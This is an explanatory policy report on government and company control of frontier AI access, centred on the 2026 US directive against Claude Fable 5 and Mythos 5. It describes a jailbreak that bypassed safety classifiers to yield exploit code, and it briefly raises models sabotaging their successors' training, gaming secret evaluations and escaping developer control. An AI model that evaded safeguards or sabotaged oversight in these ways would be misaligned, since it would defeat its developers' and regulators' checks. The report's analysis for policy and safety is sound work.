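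Restricting access might also lengthen the lag. These estimates come from a period when competitors could buy access to the best public models and train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. Distillation would become harder if governments or companies kept the best models from the public.

### Approval before release

Congress has passed no general law requiring American companies to get approval before releasing a model. The government can ask for a delay, as it did with OpenAI in June, and companies have reasons to agree, including government contracts and the threat of stricter rules. A licensing requirement for publishing weights would face a constitutional challenge, since American courts are very reluctant to let the government approve speech in advance. It is less clear that this protection would cover selling access to a model that stays on the company's servers.

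A release gate would be among the easiest controls to enforce on a closed model. There are only a few frontier developers, releases are public, and the company can withdraw the service if testers find a problem. A gate also works well against misuse by outsiders, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack has to get access first. But it does nothing about open models already in circulation, and a company can keep using its own model internally while it waits for approval.

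### How using a model at home can count as an export

Under US export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in a California office, her employer may need the same licence as if it had sent the designs to China, because she could take the knowledge home. US permanent residents and recognised refugees do not count as foreign persons under this rule.

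This fits employees who can inspect training code or other technical secrets. It fits ordinary customers less well, because they see a model's answers but not its weights or source code. The government could argue that an answer containing controlled technical information is itself an export, but most answers contain no such information. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models nevertheless used export law, and it applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

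The president also has emergency powers over foreign transactions under a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from that law, and a company could argue that the exemption covers the text a model produces.

Nationality is difficult to check. An internet address gives a rough location, which a user can disguise, and does not show citizenship. A company could ask for passports, as banks do, but many people use a model without an account with its developer. Greenberg Traurig points to sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents that pass requests to a model. If a hospital's software sends questions to Claude, the hospital would have to know which of its nurses are foreign nationals, and the software supplier would have to act on that information. Anthropic responded to the directive by switching the two models off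 for everybody.

Checks on users can still keep out people who won't go to much trouble. They are less likely to stop a well-funded group, which can hire citizens, set up a company or use stolen identities. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's distillation complaint suggest how easily a determined company can get round an account check. Strict checks are much more practical for a small group of approved users, such as a few hundred organisations.

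### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to keep powerful software from foreigners. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition and required companies to get a State Department licence to export it, because the National Security Agency wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if it used short keys, typically of 40 bits, which allow about a trillion combinations. Netscape therefore made a strong version of its web browser for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the weak version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

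Programmers undermined the controls by publishing code. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996 without charges. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so supporters later exported PGP's source code in print, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

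Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the government's licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before it could.

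Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuits. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and a 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The export controls cost American companies sales but didn't keep the technology from anyone who really wanted it. In January 2000 the government began letting companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time review.

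But the controls did affect most people abroad, who for several years used browsers with weak encryption because those were the ones they were given, though anyone determined to get strong encryption could find it. A nationality rule for AI might have a similar effect. Software also kept supporting the weak keys long after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites, including American ones, into using them.

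Frontier AI is easier to control than encryption was. An encryption program can fit on a few pages and run on any computer, while a frontier model is an enormous file that needs expensive chips and that its developer usually doesn't release. Bernstein's argument is also weaker for weights, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody reads weights for that purpose. Open-weight models are the closest parallel to encryption. Once a developer publishes one, a government faces the same problem it had with PGP, and foreign suppliers can replace American companies that withdraw.

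### The developer's own use

None of these controls on outsiders stops a company from using its best model to build the next one. Deemed export rules come closest, because they can bar a laboratory's foreign employees from using its model. But they don't restrict what the model is used for, so a laboratory staffed by US citizens could run a self-improvement loop without a licence.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the problem to the way governments regulate products. These rules assume that a company finishes a product and then sells it, so the main obligations begin at the sale. A research model has no such moment, and may gradually go from an experiment to a tool that the whole company relies on, with access to private code and the power to start training runs. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request,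 and no customers or outside researchers are there to notice problems.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to give the Energy Department code, training data and weights on request. But the ban that enforces this duty applies only to deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to someone outside the company. A company could therefore refuse to cooperate and avoid the ban by never releasing the model. Kwon and Casper add that regulators can't ask for a model they don't know exists. The leading developers are well known, so regulators seem unlikely to overlook a company, but they could easily miss a particular model or a change in what it can do.

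California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both make large developers assess the risks before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, and send regulators a confidential summary of those risks every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively". Regulators get no underlying test data, and each company decides which changes to a model are big enough to report. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to report. Since SB 53 defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold, many of the Claude models Kaplan described might fall outside these duties anyway.

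The European Union's AI Act covers more, because it includes systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But a company must submit detailed reports on what a model can do only when it places the model on the market. If the company uses the model only internally, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

The advantage of using a model first can be large. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said that the company's Astra model had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports him saying that it raised productivity so much that the team moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was praising his own product, so his claims are not a reliable measure of the advantage, but the incentive he describes is real. Patel expects companies to hold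 models back for longer as progress speeds up, because a release takes work on safeguards, legal checks and customer features that doesn't advance the company's research. A release gate would add to this work and could therefore lengthen the period when only the developer has the model, which someone worried about self-improvement would want to shorten.

Patel's remedy is to let a laboratory use a model for internal research only if it also releases the model to the public. He bases this on the claim that making a model safe for the public is only part of making it safe to build its successor. That goes too far, because a laboratory can choose and watch its internal users. But he is right to worry that monitors that miss a user's bioweapon request might also miss a model sabotaging its successor's training data.

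*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legally required waiting period that would directly delay internal use. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has already adopted a voluntary 14-day wait, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for everyone. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If a round of improvement takes three months and the full wait is added to it, a 14-day wait would make the round about 16% longer and a 90-day wait would double it. The effect would be smaller if researchers kept working with the previous model during the wait.

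A waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor only works if someone can check compliance. The rule would have to define whether asking the model to fix one line of training code counts as building a successor. An inspector would then need access to the company's logs and the skill to interpret them. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This arrangement is voluntary, so it gives the government no right to continued access if the company changes its mind.

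Other industries have permanent inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own staff at American nuclear power plants, and Chan and colleagues mention it and the federal bank supervisor as possible models. They also propose that governments prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, which would interrupt the self-improvement loop without cutting off a company's customers. But they warn that a government could abuse a badly designed system by slowing every company except one it favours.

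## What happened when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The government apparently feared that hackers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it did not publish its evidence. Anthropic found in its own tests that much weaker models could do the same things.

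### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws to release to the public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Defenders can repair the flaws they find, but an attacker who finds one before the software's maker does can use it to break into computers that run the software.

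The company made this decision about its own product, but the government soon took an interest in who could use the model. The administration opposed giving more civilians access to Mythos while the National Security Agency (NSA) kept using it, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Officials also drafted an executive order. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing The Information, reported that on 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on a plan for intelligence agencies and other government bodies to review advanced models before release. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order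 creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* attributes the delay to concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive.

Trump signed a new version of the shelved AI executive order in private on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical, but the new one cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30, which is a large difference for a company whose competitors are a few months behind.

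### What the order of 2 June set up

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about protecting computer networks. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system for reviewing new models.

The review starts with classified tests of how good a model is at hacking. The NSA director consults other officials and decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model in development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

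The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. If they had it for six weeks, the public would wait more than ten weeks in all.

The delay is meant to give defenders a head start. Suppose a new model can find hundreds of unknown flaws in hospital software. If the hospitals' suppliers get the model first, they can repair many of those flaws before an attacker can use it to find them. Another part of the order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs.

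All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that a president could not have gone further without Congress, because no existing law clearly lets the government force a company to submit a model.

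Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out could still be at a disadvantage when they bid for government contracts or want early access to other developers' models. Ten days after the order, the government used export law to restrict two models already on sale.

### The launch of 9 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

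The most important safeguards on Fable 5 are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous cybersecurity work and block the answer. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a programmer who asks an innocent question about a security flaw may get no answer, but someone who finds a small gap in the filter will often reach only harmless material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin as much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches.

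Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that someone would probably find one eventually, and that narrower methods exist for every company's models. It planned to make attacks difficult and detect them quickly, which is why it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

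### A rule about foreigners that shut out everyone

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. In the letter, the department cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day and left its other models running.

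The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it could not verify nationality in real time. Inferring nationality from users' accounts would not have helped much. If the company had 200 million users and inferred correctly 99% of the time, it would still have been wrong about two million people, and giving access to any foreigner among them might have counted as an illegal export.

Some people used the models through third-party software. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for tools that switched automatically to the newest model, because those might have sent foreign employees' requests to Fable 5 without anyone choosing it.

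American customers also lost access to the models, although the directive did not apply to them. The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still testing the models, so a directive meant to improve security also interrupted an ally's security evaluation.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Outsiders know the government's case only from other people's accounts. Anthropic says the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the administration's broader concern as misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries.

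In its 12 June statement, Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known, and did not mention the code. It disclosed the code on 30 June, along with tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

These tests are the best evidence in the dispute because they address whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. If a cheap older model can do the same job, taking Fable 5 away does not stop anyone from doing it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

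They also address only part of the worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities in Fable 5. Although the researchers who got past those safeguards obtained little, an official who learned of the bypass could reasonably wonder what a more determined attacker would get.

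Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the original safeguards and a newer version. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers were closer to the company's view than to the one implied by the directive.

Anthropic also argued that recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to every company. This seems right, since no company can prevent every bypass. But that is also a reason for a government to want fewer people to have such a model.

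Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people could discover it. Anthropic's evidence suggests the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. A government would still have to decide when to act, but with such a scale officials would at least have known what they needed to find out.

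### The terms on which the controls ended

The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, citing Wired, reported that talks in mid-June ended without a deal. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, so Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, which has more safeguards. This order makes sense if the government cared about who the users were as well as how strong the safeguards were, since officials could check a short list of organisations.

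On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models or to let foreign nationals in the United States use them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Sobhan reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The Commerce Department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

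The promise about future models probably matters most, because the directive covered two existing products, while the settlement gave the government a say in how Anthropic handles models that did not yet exist. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its research. The company presents this partly as an extension of nearly two years of voluntary testing.

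Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Miami Herald. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order in which he refused to require approval.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. But Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so the classifier may have added very little security in the cases Amazon reported. It might do more against harder versions of the technique, which Opus 4.8 could not manage. It also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

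### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

One of Anthropic's customers challenged the directive in court, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the directive would have kept them from using the models even if Anthropic had found a way to restore Americans' access. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to strike down the directive.

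Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, argued in its complaint that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A ruling could have settled whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export when the model's weights never leave the developer's machines. But Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said that companies building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

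Eighteen days is a short time for a lawsuit. If the government lifts each restriction within a few weeks, customers may never get a ruling on whether it was legal, unless a court acts unusually fast or agrees to decide after the restriction has ended. Anthropic could have sued too, but it had good reason to negotiate instead, because it needed the government's cooperation to get its product back. It was already fighting the government in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

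### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said publicly that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad one.

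The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a programme is not really voluntary if the government has just punished another company. The Center is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the dates support its argument. The controls on Anthropic were still in force when OpenAI agreed to the limited launch, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused.

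Still, one directive and one delayed release fall well short of a licensing system. Under a licensing law, a company would know what it had to submit, how long a decision could take and where it could appeal. OpenAI knew none of this, but it had no legal duty to wait, and nobody knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had launched anyway.

The government was also trying to bring in companies that had not agreed to reviews. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June that the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of another developer holding back a release because the government asked. It shows that an informal request can be enough when there are only a few companies and each has seen what happened to Anthropic.

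### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the review framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. The executive order had classified the hacking tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

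On 4 August officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments, and detailed logs would record who used them. Officials from several parts of the government would take part, so no single office would be responsible. It was unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether any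 foreign government could be one.

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release, so the review can protect defenders only for the few months until open models catch up.

Secrecy makes the framework less useful to companies that have not seen it. A small developer cannot plan for a review if it does not know what triggers one. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that developers of open models had largely been left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the text. There is a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because a developer that had seen them could train a model to score low. That reason does not apply to how long a review lasts or who makes the decision. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains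 hidden* reported on 10 September that the text was still not public.

In late September, after a meeting with Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for independent audits and strong internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. By December 2026 the government had not put Fable 5 back under export controls. Congress had bills on the subject, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, but had not passed a general law on when the government may block a model's release.

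### How far the precedent reaches

Anthropic shut down both models within hours, which shows that a government can stop a closed model quickly when the company cooperates. It is less clear whether officials needed to act before checking the evidence. Anthropic could say that evening that other public models found the same flaws, and officials could have made that comparison before sending the letter.

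One reason to act first is that a government can reverse a suspension but cannot undo a wave of attacks on hospitals. This is a good argument for pausing access for a few days while testers work, but a weaker one for an 18-day suspension without a published explanation, especially when the suspension also took the models away from people who were testing them.

The case shows little about what a government could do about recursive self-improvement. The June order's tests measure how good a model is at hacking, so a model could be excellent at AI research and still fall below the threshold. The two abilities may often rise together, since both depend on programming. The tests might therefore identify many of the models that matter for self-improvement, but only late, because the 30 days come just before release and officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models. By then a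 company may have been using the model in its own research for months.

The most direct limit on AI research came from Anthropic rather than the government's directive. Fable 5's 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety, disclosed limits on what the model would do for AI researchers and developers. Fortune (2026) reported a major backlash within hours of the launch, two days before the government stepped in over hacking.

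## Who should decide on access: governments, companies, an international body, or no one?

A national government, the companies, an international body or the whole public could control access to superintelligent AI, or everyone could agree not to build it yet. The easiest option to arrange is for private companies to build the models and a regulator to have the power to stop them. But proposals for this mostly cover public releases, and recursive self-improvement happens before a release. If AI improves itself very fast, no purely national arrangement would deal with the race between countries.

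### Why restrict access at all?

Chan and colleagues give several reasons for controlling access that apply whoever decides. AI could make it easier to misuse biology and computer networks. It might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, ship it and inject people one at a time. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of software, so defenders might keep up.

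People could also lose oversight of the research. As AI takes over more of the work, they get fewer chances to notice that something is wrong, and eventually they may lack the expertise to recognise it. Institutions also change slowly, so laws, courts and stockpiles of medical equipment could arrive too late.

These reasons support different restrictions. Denying the public access to a model limits misuse, but it might weaken oversight of the laboratory because fewer outsiders would know the model well. Chan and colleagues also warn that an intelligence explosion could put one company or state far ahead of everyone who is supposed to check it, which is a reason to worry about whoever controls access.

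| Arrangement | Who builds the AI | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|
| State project | A government facility or its contractors | The national government |
| Companies under a regulator | Several companies | The companies, unless a regulator or court stops them |
| Companies alone | Several companies | Their managers and, to some extent, shareholders |
| International body | Companies under inspection, or a joint laboratory | The member states |
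| Prohibition | Nobody for now | Nobody, until certain conditions hold |
| Open access | Anyone with enough chips | Nobody |

### A state-run project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence would matter so much to military power that the US government would not leave it to start-ups. He expected a government project by 2027 or 2028, probably with AI companies working for the state much as aircraft makers do. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI.

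The case for a state project is largely about security. Harris and Harris (2025), who work at the consultancy Gladstone AI, make this case in *America's Superintelligence Project*, drawing on interviews with more than 100 people, including laboratory staff and intelligence professionals. Insiders told them that foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. American agencies do not spy on American companies, so Harris and Harris think China may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does. A company in a race has little reason to spend years guarding against foreign spies, but a government can order and fund that work. However, most of the witnesses are anonymous and parts of the text are blacked out, so outsiders cannot check how common the thefts were.

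Harris and Harris also give good reasons to doubt that a state project would work. American data centres depend on Chinese components, and moving production home would take years, so a project built in a hurry could contain spying equipment from the start. They say a large fraction of the researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, which they regard as a security risk. The project would lose much of its talent if it excluded these researchers, but keeping them would leave in place a risk it was partly meant to remove. They also accept that superintelligence may be uncontrollable, in which case state ownership would not help.

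Many people would also fear what the state might do with such a project. Harris and Harris want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or group could use the AI unchecked, and a plan for eventually sharing the benefits with ordinary Americans. But the US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, so the comparison is not very reassuring. Somebody would also have to check the instructions given to a superintelligence, which might come all day, whereas orders to use nuclear weapons would be extremely rare.

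### Private companies that need permission

Anthropic says it wants companies to keep building the models under a law that lets the government block or deter dangerous releases. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for legal authority to do this that goes beyond both current law and the bills then before Congress. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which sets out how this might work, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The computation threshold is a tenth of California's, so the framework would cover many models that California's law might miss.

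Each developer would test its models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. An independent evaluator with access to the models would then publish a review. If the developer skipped a step, or the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

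In one version of this plan, the agency may act only on a fixed list of violations, not on its own view of the risk. Under that version, officials could have restricted Fable 5 in response to Amazon's report only if the developer's assessment or an independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published two days before the government restricted his company's models. But aviation regulators have learned from a century of crashes, and Anthropic admits in its framework that AI does not yet have a mature system of independent evaluators.

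Critics object that the industry is writing its own rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. As Stanciuc (2026) describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would be the only agency that could suspend a model. It would first have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

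The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the company they check. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic's June framework had warned about this problem and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft bill left out some things the company wanted, partly because Anthropic was still working out how to turn its newest ideas into law. Mowshowitz answers that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for. That seems fair, although Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part that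 overrides state laws.

The word "imminent" is probably a bigger problem for recursive self-improvement than the dollar figure, because a model that speeds up research may be dangerous mainly through the models it helps to build months later. According to Stanciuc, the risk must also come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so automated research alone would not justify blocking a model. In November Amodei went further and listed "speed limits" on self-improvement among five principles for a law.

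### Companies and their shareholders

Without such a law, American companies mostly decide for themselves. They know their models better than any official does, and they can act quickly, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos Preview from the public. Amodei believes that good practices spread through competition. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

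Competition can also push companies to take more risks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei is asking for a slower race while his own company, Anthropic, is winning it. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Anthropic was not concerned enough to delay its stock market listing. He doubts that outside evaluators alone would make much difference. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish those that don't.

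The companies' leaders no longer argue that they should decide on access alone. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Amodei and Altman asked governments to set safeguards and to keep the power of AI from being concentrated in one company or country, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that one or more private companies build advanced AI under government oversight and let investors around the world buy shares. A Brazilian pension fund or the Indian government could then own part of the company that built superintelligence. These shareholders would profit if the company succeeded, so they would have less reason to sabotage its work or start a rival project. The proposal also relies on existing company law and property rights, whereas a world AI agency would have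 to start almost from nothing.

When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it sold about $81 billion worth of shares and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Even the largest public offering on record therefore covered only about 5% of the company, and people without savings could not buy any of it.

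Owning shares in an AI company also doesn't guarantee access to its models. If a foreign pension fund had owned part of Anthropic in June, its members would still have lost access to Fable 5. A supporter of the proposal could argue, probably correctly, that people in poor countries would get even less from a secret American state project, but that argument is about who profits and doesn't settle who may use a dangerous model.

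### An international agency or a joint laboratory

An international agency could inspect AI companies, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. A more ambitious plan is a joint laboratory, somewhat like the European physics laboratory CERN, that would be the only place allowed to build the most powerful models. Its members would no longer have to race each other, and none would get a lead that frightened the rest. But they would have to give up their own frontier projects and trust the laboratory to share the results.

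Governments have so far asked for something closer to inspection than to control over access. On 21 September 2026 the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with the support of leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Finland, and the president of the European Commission. They want mandatory tests before release, and they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. States might reach a decision at such a meeting, but they do not say the institution could forbid anything.

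Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also proposed a global "technology stability" body, as Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls at the UN for coordination but said the situation required practical solutions.

Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of the September call. Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control did not justify new global governance. If the two leading AI powers did not join an international agency, it would mostly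 inspect companies that are behind theirs.

Supporters can reply that governments should develop inspection methods now, so that a deal is possible if Washington and Beijing change their minds. On 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that they could be close to automating AI research, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI, but did not yet ask any company to slow down.

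The countries behind the September call also have some leverage. The Dutch prime minister signed it, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But it is hard to imagine the Netherlands using that leverage to pressure the United States.

### Nobody, until it is safe

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, called in its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed. As a more immediate step, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*,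 wants governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have found out how to make it safe.

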